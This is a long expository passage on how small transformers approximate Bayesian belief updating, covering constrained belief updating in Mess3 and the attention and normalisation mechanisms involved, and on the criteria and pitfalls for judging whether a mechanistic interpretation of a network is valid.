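If the hidden state never changed, addition would be enough to update beliefs. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the formula for that case, in which the log posterior is the log prior plus one term for each observation, minus a normalising constant. In Mess3, however, the state can move between observations. Accounting for a move mixes the probabilities themselves, which is more complicated on a log scale, so there is no obvious scale on which both the observation and transition steps are sums.

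### One correction per symbol

Piotrowski and colleagues propose that the attention layer computes the following sum instead, which they call constrained belief updating:

approximate belief = π + Σ [Pr(current state | one past symbol) − π]

Here π is the belief of someone who has seen nothing, one third for each state, and the sum runs over all the symbols so far. Each bracket is the change in belief that one symbol would cause if it were the only one the observer had seen. A 0 that has just appeared would raise the belief in state 0 from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An older 0 counts for less, because the process may have moved since. Each step of distance multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 here. After three 0s the sum is

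0.333 + 0.267 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.55²) = 0.827

| Number of 0s in a row | Exact belief in state 0 | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Long run | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum is overconfident because it treats the symbols as separate pieces of evidence. Two 0s in a row are largely evidence for the same thing, that the process is in state 0 and has stayed there, so the sum counts much of that evidence twice. The result can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If α were 0.7, a long run of 0s would give state 0 a "probability" of 1.15 and each of the other states −0.07.

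For Mess3, this sum is equivalent to a delta rule that moves the estimate for state 0 by 45 per cent of the distance to 0.926 after every 0, and by 45 per cent of the distance to 0.037 after any other symbol. Starting from 0.333, the first 0 gives 0.333 + 0.45 × (0.926 − 0.333) = 0.6, as before. A recurrent learner would apply the rule one symbol at a time, while an attention layer can compute the result for the whole sequence at once. In both cases the rule is simple enough to write on one line, as the argument from limited capacity predicts.

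### How attention carries out the sum

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer on about 15 million symbols for each combination of x and α, and recorded its activations for every sequence of up to ten symbols. An attention head multiplies vectors, called value vectors, by weights and adds them up. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the value vectors fell into three clusters, one for each symbol, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The weights hardly depended on which symbols had appeared, and were multiplied by about 0.55 with each step of distance. The value vector therefore determines the direction of the correction, and the weight shrinks it with distance. The current symbol's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network, contributes to the newest correction.

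A head's weights must add up to 1. Extra weight on the first symbol can make this compatible with a sum that gains a term at every step. If every position after the first puts the same weight on itself, the weights always add up to 1 provided that the second position gives the first symbol 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times the weight that later positions give their immediate predecessors. The first value vector must then be shorter by the same factor. Piotrowski and colleagues observed both a much larger weight on the first symbol at the second position and a correspondingly shorter vector. However, the embeddings at the first two positions point in the opposite direction to the one their theory predicts, and they do not know why.

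They checked the theory mainly by comparing shapes. Each belief about the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. The points for all possible sequences form the belief-state geometry, which for Mess3 is the fractal that Shai and colleagues had found in a transformer's residual stream. The constrained sum produces a different fractal, in which every new symbol shrinks the whole figure by the same factor and shifts it towards one corner. The residual stream showed this second fractal after the attention layer and the exact belief-state geometry after the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

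The comparison tests the shape of the figure but not its size, which matters when reading the numbers in the table. Piotrowski and colleagues also give a shorter formula for the corrections, which leaves out what a symbol reveals about the state before the latest move. With that formula, three 0s give 0.684 and a long run gives 0.754, so the first stage would be underconfident. The two formulas produce the same figure at different sizes, so the plots cannot distinguish between them, though they can distinguish either one from exact inference. With either formula, a long run of 0s lies 2.2 times as far from the centre of the triangle as a single 0, compared with 1.8 times under exact inference.

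The match was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. Even at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the match was incomplete. Under the theory, the whole pattern lies in a plane, but the best-fitting plane accounted for only 89 per cent of the variance in the activations after attention.

### When one head is not enough

If x is above one third, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process always leaves its current state, so a 0 that makes state 0 likely now makes it unlikely one step later and somewhat more likely the step after that. The corrections from an old symbol should therefore alternate in sign and halve in size at each step. A single attention head cannot produce both positive and negative corrections from the same symbol, because its attention weights cannot be negative and it has only one value vector for a given symbol at a given position.

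Two attention heads can divide the symbols between them, one attending to those at even distances and the other to those at odd distances, with value vectors that point in opposite directions. Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in networks with two heads, while networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse forecasts. This is good evidence for the theory, because a property of the data alone predicted how many heads the network would need.

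### From the sum to the belief

The feed-forward layer has to leave 0.6 unchanged and lower 0.827 to 0.788 and 0.926 to 0.818. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this adjustment as a smooth warping that stretches some regions of the triangle and compresses others, but they have no formula for it. The one-line rule therefore captures only part of what the network does.

The warping also cannot make the result exact if the layer can use only the sum, the current symbol and the position. The sequences 1111111100 and 1110010010 both have ten symbols and end in 0, and their sums for state 0 are almost identical, at 0.658 and 0.657. Their exact beliefs are 0.653 and 0.626. The layer would have to turn a difference of 0.001 into one of 0.027, which a smooth function is unlikely to do. Using the same next-symbol forecast for both sequences, between the two exact forecasts, would increase the loss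 by only about 0.00002 nats.

Even the uncorrected sum would predict well. After a long run of 0s, it would give another 0 a probability of 0.464 instead of 0.440, which raises the loss by 0.0011 nats. A researcher who looked only at the loss could easily have concluded that attention was already computing the exact belief.

### Networks that come closer to the exact posterior

The finding that started this line of work concerned only what a transformer represents. Shai and colleagues' linear map recovered the Mess3 beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. When they fitted the map to only a fifth of the inputs, it did nearly as well on the rest. They said they had not tested whether the network computes a Bayesian update. They also mention a transformer that someone built by hand to solve their second process perfectly. No linear map recovers the beliefs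 from that transformer, so a network can forecast exactly without storing its beliefs in a linearly recoverable form.

In Mess3 the probabilities of moving are the same in every sequence, so training can build the factor of 0.55 into the weights. Agarwal and colleagues set a harder task, in which every sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model and began with a description of that model. They trained a nine-layer transformer on 20 observations per sequence, and the entropy of its forecasts, a measure of their uncertainty, differed from that of the exact forecasts by only 0.000075 bits.

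Depth does not rule this out, because multiplying neighbouring tables in pairs would take five rounds for 20 observations and six for 50, but nobody has shown that the network uses this method. On longer sequences the error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But the error at 50 is almost 400 times the error at 20, which would be unexpected if the network had learned the exact update.

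They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but rose to 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. Two networks can therefore both match Bayesian inference almost exactly at the training length and still have learned very different procedures.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared four designs. One was Mamba, a recurrent design in which the current input controls how the state changes. Another was a plain feed-forward network, which received the whole sequence at once and had neither attention nor recurrence. In the recall task, a network saw a list of pairs and had to supply the partner of a given item.

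| Design | Secret matching (error in bits) | Hidden Markov models (error in bits) | Recall (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

The LSTM's failure on hidden Markov models is surprising because the task requires one update per symbol, which is what a recurrent network does. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot carry beliefs forward as the hidden state changes. That conclusion is probably too general, since Shai and colleagues cite work showing that recurrent networks represent the belief states of Mess3, where every sequence comes from the same process. The LSTM may instead have trouble reading a new set of probabilities from the start of each sequence and then multiplying by them.

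The transformer in this table had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the transformer described above, although both have about 2.7 million weights. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they tuned the earlier one for the task and matched this one to the competing designs. If tuning matters that much, Mamba's lead over this transformer is weak evidence that its design is better suited to belief updating.

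### Averaging evidence and recovering the count

Attention limits the calculation even when the hidden quantity stays fixed. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each. A cause takes one of two values with equal probability, and each of its two effects matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The network receives the cause and its effects in random order and predicts the next symbol.

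Suppose each effect matches its cause with probability 0.8. One positive effect then makes a positive cause 4 times as likely as a negative one. Two positive effects make it 16 times as likely, and two that disagree cancel out. In log-odds, the evidence adds up. But the networks' attention approximately averaged the symbols, and the average of two positive effects is no stronger evidence for a positive cause than one positive effect. After attention, the internal belief had only three values, for evidence in favour, against, or balanced.

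The missing count came from the final normalisation, a standard step that divides the vector at each position by its size. Part of the vector identifies which variables have appeared. Averaging these parts for two symbols partly cancels them, so the vector is smaller after two symbols than after one, and dividing by this smaller size makes the belief larger. This effect brought the networks close to the Bayesian answer.

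To test whether this mechanism generalised, Mohammadpour and Franke chose one context in which the networks were never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects. The networks still got the direction of the evidence right there, but their log-odds fell short of twice the value for a single effect. The vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the other contexts, so the normalisation amplified the belief too little.

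Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the networks' internal belief directly. If the belief in a positive cause is 0.8, the unseen effect should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When they shifted the belief, the forecasts for the cause and the unseen effect moved together approximately as this calculation requires. The belief therefore functions as a posterior should, even though no part of the network looks like Bayes' rule.

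### What more layers and training buy

If these approximations result from limited capacity, larger networks should come closer to exact inference. Feder and Urbanke's comparison covers six kinds of source, including the coins and the hidden pairs of values. In a third, 64 symbols stand for pairs under a fixed mapping. Two more are Markov chains with 64 symbols. In one, the next-symbol probabilities are drawn separately for each current symbol, and in the other they share an unknown preference for certain symbols. The last is a mixture of the three 64-symbol sources, in which the network also has to work out which kind it is seeing. The table gives the excess loss over the exact Bayesian predictor in bits per symbol, with two values where Feder and Urbanke report two training runs.

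| Source and point of measurement | Two layers | More layers | Training of the larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) | Same |
| Separate probabilities, largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) | Same |
| Mixture, after 4 symbols | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.005 and 0.003 (four layers) | Same |
| Hidden pairs, after 1,024 symbols | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 (eight layers, both runs) | More |

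The first three rows give clearer evidence because the amount of training stayed the same and the gap still fell by more than half. The larger networks have more weights as well as more layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. On the chains with a shared preference, eight layers and more training brought the gap below 0.007 bits at every point tested.

The most striking case is the hidden pairs, where the exact predictor averages over 259,459,200 possible pairings. The largest network in the study has 26 million weights, so it can hardly be tracking each pairing separately, yet it ends up within 0.002 bits of the exact average. Some calculation that takes less compute must give nearly the same answer, but nobody has identified it.

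Feder and Urbanke also tested whether their networks share the Bayesian predictor's mistakes. After training the networks on the fixed pairs, they shuffled the labels of the 64 symbols without adjusting either predictor for the change. The Bayesian predictor still assumed the old pairs, and after 1,024 symbols from one such source, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor using the true probabilities. The transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. In another test, they replaced both sets of transition probabilities partway through a sequence. The theory predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. There would be no reason to expect nearly the same losses from a network that had merely learned a good general method of forecasting.

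### Where the gap stays

Gagnon and colleagues' transformers made near-exact forecasts after a thousand symbols from a family of about 12,000 hidden Markov models. They diverged most from exact inference over the first few symbols, when the evidence is still ambiguous. Each model has 20 hidden states, so an exact predictor that tracks each model separately must carry up to 245,760 probabilities. Once the evidence has singled out one model, 20 are enough. Even the largest network has only 512 numbers in its residual stream at each position. The hidden Markov models share many parts, so a more compact calculation may exist, but the networks apparently did not learn it.

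The gap remained even in Gagnon and colleagues' largest network, which had 25 million weights. Their remedy was to sample possible tasks. With five samples, their smallest network, which had 1.1 million weights, performed about as well as an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million. But they deliberately made the sampling module larger than necessary and didn't count it in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that sampling saves computation overall.

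They also did not identify what the networks compute while the evidence is ambiguous. They suggest that the forecasts are accurate at first because the networks have memorised how often short combinations of symbols occur, which stops working once there are too many combinations to store. Just after that point, the networks measurably depart from Bayesian inference, but they found no simple algorithm that explains why. Such a departure does not support the argument from limited capacity until someone finds the rule behind it.

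### Where the method changes

A transformer may use different calculations even on closely related problems. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) gave two-layer transformers some labelled points from two classes and asked which class a new point belonged to. The best rule compares how likely the point is under each class. In one task, the classes had different centres, so the rule depends on where the point lies along the line between the centres. In the other, the classes had the same centre but different spreads, so only the point's distance from the centre matters.

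On the task with different spreads, the transformers were right 83.0 per cent of the time, close to the 84.0 per cent of an ideal classifier that knew the true distributions. On the task with different centres, they were right 78.3 per cent of the time, against 84.6 per cent for the ideal classifier. Chaudhry and Gadkari infer from the larger shortfall that the network approximates the rule there. But an exact Bayesian would also lose accuracy because it has to estimate the distributions from the examples. It would probably lose more on the second task, which requires estimating a direction and a centre point instead of just two spreads. A fairer comparison would be with an exact Bayesian that sees only the examples the network sees.

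When the centres moved much further from zero than they had in training, the correlation between the network's output and the correct log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. This drop is a better sign of approximation. The learned rule works best near the training conditions, much like the adjustments that Lin and colleagues' participants made to new levels of noise.

The internal calculations were also different. When the centres differed, some heads in the first layer already pushed the output towards the final decision. When the spreads differed, the first layer contributed almost nothing directly, and the decision emerged only in the second. This makes sense because the network has to square the coordinates before it can compare distances. Chaudhry and Gadkari acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

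A network can also switch methods within a single sequence. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on several interleaved series of numbers, each following its own fixed rule. A label marked which series was about to resume. The network needed the label to forecast the first item after it. From the second item on, the network could use the numbers themselves to identify the series, and it largely ignored the label, though it was still valid. They found that separate circuits made the two kinds of forecast, and that the ability to forecast the later items appeared much earlier in training. They saw a similar gap between the first and second words of a translation task in OLMo, an openly available language model.

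The first method is more like looking up an entry in a table, while the second resembles Bayesian inference because it narrows down the possible series from the evidence. A researcher who tested only the later items would therefore describe the network as approximately Bayesian and miss the lookup method.

The closest parallel to the fading corrections in large language models comes from *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025), which compares the models' updates with a Bayesian filter that gives old evidence less and less weight. The updates followed the filter closely and were more stable when the model gave more weight to past evidence. But the filter was a limited approximation, and this limitation accounted for much of the models' total divergence.

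## What an explanation by a simple algorithm establishes

Constrained belief updating can be written in one line and accounts for much of what one small transformer does. This one example is not enough to establish the last premise of the argument from limited capacity, which holds that any computation within a limited learner's capacity will be simple enough for someone to write down. A computation can use few resources and still be hard to understand. To find out whether such computations are generally interpretable, we need a definition of "interpretable" that some of them could fail to meet.

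### Four conditions

A reasonable definition is that a learner is interpretable if someone can state an algorithm that meets four conditions:

1. It is short enough for a person to work through an example by hand.
2. It predicts the learner's outputs on new inputs, which played no part in finding it.
3. The quantities it keeps track of match the learner's internal states.
4. When someone changes one of those states, the output changes as the algorithm implies.

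A learner can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A complete table of its forecasts predicts them perfectly but is far too long to read. Agarwal and colleagues' transformer with no attention in its top layers matched Bayes' rule on sequences of 20 observations but was badly wrong on sequences of 50, so Bayes' rule did not describe its behavior at new lengths.

To test the last condition, researchers can copy internal states between inputs, as Chlon and colleagues did with the counts of heads and flips. If a network uses Laplace's formula, replacing its count of three heads in four flips with a count of one head should lower its forecast from 0.667 to 0.333. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

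An algorithm's description can be short without being easy to understand. Binz and colleagues' penalised networks had descriptions of less than about 1,000 bits, the length of a sentence or two, but those bits specify connection strengths, and reading them out would explain nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

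The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Methods for interpreting networks can go wrong in a similar way. In one demonstration, a simple decoder partly distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on such networks. If the trained network gives a clearer result than all of 20 randomised copies, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21.

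### What a learner computes and how

We can test what a learner computes by predicting its outputs, and how it does so by matching and changing its internal states. The neuroscientist David Marr divided such questions into three levels of analysis, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits, starting from the last and carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform these steps.

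In the coin example, the computational-level description is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. One algorithm counts heads and flips and applies Laplace's formula. An equivalent algorithm, the delta rule, stores its latest forecast and moves it toward each new outcome by a fraction of the difference between them, and that fraction shrinks with each flip.

He and colleagues ask researchers to say which level a claim concerns. A match with the Bayesian forecasts shows near-optimal performance, which is a finding at the computational level. It can't support the premise that limited learners have simple algorithms, because that premise concerns the algorithmic level.

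### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much a match at the computational level explains. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love compared attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone to behaviourism, which also set aside what happens inside the head. Their reply to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), again distinguishes "Fundamentalism", which is limited as a theory because it neglects psychological mechanisms, from "Enlightenment", which combines mechanisms with rational analysis.

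Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object that Bayesian models are too flexible. A modeller whose predictions fail can change the prior, the likelihood or the payoffs until the model fits the data, and so present almost any behaviour as near-optimal. They also object that modellers rarely compare their theories with non-Bayesian ones that assume people are reasonably good at the task. Such theories necessarily make predictions similar to those of the Bayesian account, so data that fit one may fit the other equally well.

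Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, reply that this confuses models with the framework used to build them. A model with a stated prior makes predictions that can fail, while the Bayesian framework cannot fail in that way, just as the germ theory of disease and the idea that thought emerges from networks of simple units cannot. They also argue that other models have just as much freedom and that Bayesian modellers are merely more open about it. For example, many network models of reading use the logarithm of a word's frequency only because it fits the data.

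They do not believe that people compute exact Bayesian answers. For example, people have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and can recognise thousands of odours, and exact inference over all of these is intractable. The optimal solution instead explains behaviour by its function, much as aerodynamics explains bird flight without describing muscle or bone. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) say that in practice researchers also take a successful model as evidence that people are near-optimal.

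The reply is convincing when researchers fix the prior in advance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this in 2006 by measuring how everyday quantities are distributed and using those measurements to derive the predictions people would be expected to make. But accepting the reply also means accepting that a successful Bayesian model does not identify a mechanism, which the argument from limited capacity is meant to do.

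The optimal solution can still guide the search for a mechanism, because it specifies what the mechanism has to approximate. Griffiths and colleagues describe a model by Shi and others in which people store examples of past events and recall those that resemble the present one. Suppose someone remembers three coins, with biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and sees a new coin land heads seven times in ten. Averaging the three biases, weighted by how well each fits these flips, gives a 0.69 probability of heads on the next flip, close to the 0.667 given by Laplace's rule. The procedure uses only memory and similarity, but the remembered coins serve as a prior.

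Piotrowski and colleagues found constrained belief updating in a similar way, by asking how much of the exact update an attention layer could carry out. Researchers who start from the optimal solution risk finding only approximations to it. For example, in Ji-An and colleagues' study, a monkey's valuation of a failing option drifted towards its valuation of the other option. Someone looking for approximate Bayesian inference could easily have missed this rule.

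### Cheap computations that are hard to read

A tight limit can make a learner harder to read. Suppose a network has two units and must keep track of three yes-or-no features, of which usually no more than one is present. It can represent the features as three directions in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, the network measures how far its state points in that feature's direction. The reading is 1 if only that feature is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. If two features are present at once, each reads only 0.5, but the arrangement works well as long as that is rare. The first unit responds to all three features, whereas a network with three units could have given each feature its own unit.

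Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that units of this kind make language models harder to interpret. Still, a researcher who finds the three directions can undo the packing. The algorithm that uses the features may be simple, since packing makes an algorithm harder to find but does not lengthen it.

The algorithm itself can also be long. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with up to 70 billion weights answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concentrated on Llama 3 8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits. They looked for the model's arithmetic circuit, a small set of its parts that is enough for the task. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation together at the last position, and the feed-forward layers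 then raise the score of the right answer.

For each arithmetic operation, about 200 units in each of 16 feed-forward layers were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these 3,200 units to recognisable rules. One unit, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to a feature of one input, such as whether the first number is even.

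Several rules together determine the answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules are needed to narrow these to one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

They tested the account by silencing units. Silencing all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where the rule applied. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. In Pythia, another of the models, silencing the 25 most relevant units per layer for each problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The account also helps to explain mistakes. Plenty of rules applied to the problems Llama got wrong, but they supported the correct answer slightly less than on problems it got right.

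This is a counterexample to the idea that computations that use few resources are easy to read. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers, zero included, and get at most 1,000, so 3,200 units are much more compact than a table of answers. But the method children learn at school takes a few lines, while a full description of the network's method would run to thousands of entries. A one-sentence summary could say that the network combines the outputs of many overlapping rules about ranges and remainders, but this wouldn't predict which problems the model will get wrong. The full description might, but no one could work through it by hand.

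Nikankin and colleagues did not test whether a resource limit causes the model to work this way, although the result fits what one would expect of a learner with plenty of storage and few sequential steps. They also chose the types of rule themselves and counted a unit as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent, so some of the order they found may come from their categories. They note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

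### Several algorithms for one network

Even a short algorithm that passes every test may have rivals that pass too. Méloux and colleagues showed this with XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are many ways to build it from simpler logical steps, including

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

One experiment used a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR and small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 85 different circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings of its units as logical steps. A second search started with two candidate algorithms and tested places in the network where each might be running. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

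The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Both trends offer some support to the argument from limited capacity, because networks with little spare capacity had fewer rival explanations.

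The numbers probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. That distinction matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but not to someone who asks which algorithm it uses. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody has shown how common such competing explanations are in large language models.

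Some rival algorithms barely differ. Of the two algorithms for the coin, one stores the forecast and the other stores the number of heads, but anyone who knows the number of flips can convert either number into the other. Every change to the internal state under one description corresponds to a change under the other, so swapping states could not distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for such cases by letting researchers declare in advance which differences don't count.

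If the remaining candidates differ in ways that matter, the paper recommends reporting all of them. To shorten the list, it suggests restricting the allowed descriptions when they are too flexible, and using more targeted interventions when the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. For some purposes, any explanation that predicts and controls the network is enough, but explanations that make the same predictions on every input tested so far may make different predictions on untested inputs.

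### Learners that short inputs pin down

For some limited learners, agreement on all short inputs guarantees agreement on all inputs. The plain counter for the coin, for example, is a deterministic machine with five memory states. A result Edward Moore published in 1956 implies that if two such machines make the same guesses on all 511 sequences of up to eight flips, they agree on sequences of any length. A researcher who knew that a learner had no more than five states, and could restart it before each sequence, could therefore test a proposed five-state algorithm completely in an afternoon. For machines with 256 states, the test would need sequences of up to 510 flips, and there are more than 10¹⁵³ of those.

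*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) proves a similar result for learners whose memory can grow with the input. It compares two learners that repeat a string of symbols backwards. The first stores each symbol under its position, so if it has practised on strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it will do at position 41. The second moves a counter up for each symbol it hears and down for each symbol it says. It uses the counter's value only to look up the symbol it heard when the counter last had that value. This learner can face only eight different situations, and it has met them all by the time it has reversed a string of two symbols.

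The theorem concerns learners of the second type. For every task, there is a length N such that any such learner that answers correctly on all inputs up to length N also answers correctly on every longer input its memory can hold. This is because a learner with finitely many situations and actions can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule first fails at some length, and N is the largest of these lengths.

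The guarantee holds only if the learner has a fixed, finite number of internal states and of kinds of stored record. Its decisions must depend only on its state, the current symbol and the records it finds by matching, not on a quantity such as position or elapsed time that takes new values as the input grows. The guarantee also stops holding once the learner runs out of memory.

N can be very large, and spare capacity makes it larger. He and Wu illustrate this with "quus", a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A learner with spare states can behave like this by counting the symbols and changing its answers after a certain point. If the correct procedure needs k states and the learner may have K, then N is at least K/k, rounded down, minus 1. For example, if the procedure needs two states and the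 learner has 200 available, correct answers on every input of up to 98 symbols would not rule out a failure at 99 symbols.

He and Wu built such a learner and trained its controller on short strings. When trained on binary addition with inputs of up to ten symbols, it learned a rule that matched addition on those inputs but not on longer ones. When trained on inputs of up to twenty symbols, it correctly added between 99.2 and 100 per cent of pairs of hundred-bit numbers. Learners trained to reverse at most five symbols could reverse a million once He and Wu enlarged their memory. By comparison, 19 ordinary transformers mastered various tasks on strings of up to 40 symbols, but none kept its accuracy on longer strings.

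This is the best theoretical support for a link between limited capacity and predictability, since a learner with fewer spare states needs shorter tests. It doesn't show that the learner is readable, because the theorem determines the learner's outputs but not which of several correct procedures produces them. The controller in the experiments was a recurrent network with 256 units. The guarantee also requires correct answers on every input up to length N, whereas experimenters can usually only sample, since there are over two trillion strings of up to 40 zeros and ones. The theorem doesn't cover exact inference even in the simplest case, because Laplace's formula uses the numbers of heads and flips, which can grow without limit.

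### Measuring a partial explanation

Most proposed algorithms will describe a network well but imperfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the standard definition of a match between an algorithm and a network is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to discuss. A simple alternative is to report how much of the network's divergence from a baseline the algorithm removes:

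share explained = 1 − (divergence of the algorithm from the network) / (divergence of the baseline from the network)

The baseline is a forecast that requires no insight, such as the network's average forecast. If the baseline diverges from the network's forecasts by 0.040 nats on average and the algorithm diverges by 0.002, the share explained is 95 per cent.

Economists use the same idea to judge theories of human behaviour. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines a theory's completeness as its improvement over a naive baseline, divided by the largest improvement any theory could achieve with the same information. By this measure, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95 per cent complete, although its raw errors looked large. The best model of how people try to produce random sequences was 24 per cent complete. When outcomes are drawn from a network's own forecasts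 and predictions are scored by log loss, completeness equals the share explained, because the unavoidable loss cancels out.

Nikankin and colleagues use a measure of the same form for their arithmetic circuit, which accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. That figure is about which parts of the network matter, and they obtained it before working out what those parts do. A high share is therefore not evidence that anyone understands the circuit.

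An algorithm with many adjustable parts might fit any data well. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports restrictiveness alongside completeness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that researchers measure restrictiveness by fitting the model to made-up data sets and seeing how closely it can match them. If an algorithm explains 95 per cent of a network's behaviour but could do nearly as well on arbitrary behaviour, the 95 per cent means little. Measuring restrictiveness lets researchers check Bowers and Davis's complaint about flexible models.

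The share is an average, so it doesn't show where the errors are. An average divergence of 0.002 nats could mean that the algorithm is slightly off on every input, forecasting 0.532 whenever the network forecasts 0.5. It could also mean that the algorithm matches the network exactly on 999 inputs in 1,000 and diverges by 2 nats on the other, giving an outcome a 10 per cent chance when the network gives it 95 per cent.

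The delta rule with a rate of 0.3 shows how this can mislead. Suppose a researcher explains it with a rule that gives the last four flips the correct weights and treats all earlier flips as half heads and half tails. If the coin is fair and we measure the difference by squared error instead of divergence, this explanation removes 94 per cent of the difference between the delta rule and a constant forecast of 0.5. But after 20 heads in a row, the probability of tails is about 0.0004 under the delta rule and 0.12 under the explanation, 300 times as high.

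With a fair coin, 20 flips all land heads about once in a million attempts, so a test on typical sequences would almost never reveal the problem. With a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, all 20 flips land heads in 12 per cent of attempts. The natural baseline for that coin is a constant forecast of 0.9, and against it the same explanation removes only 36 per cent of the difference. A researcher who reports the share of the difference removed should therefore name the inputs and the baseline, and report the largest errors and the inputs that produce them.
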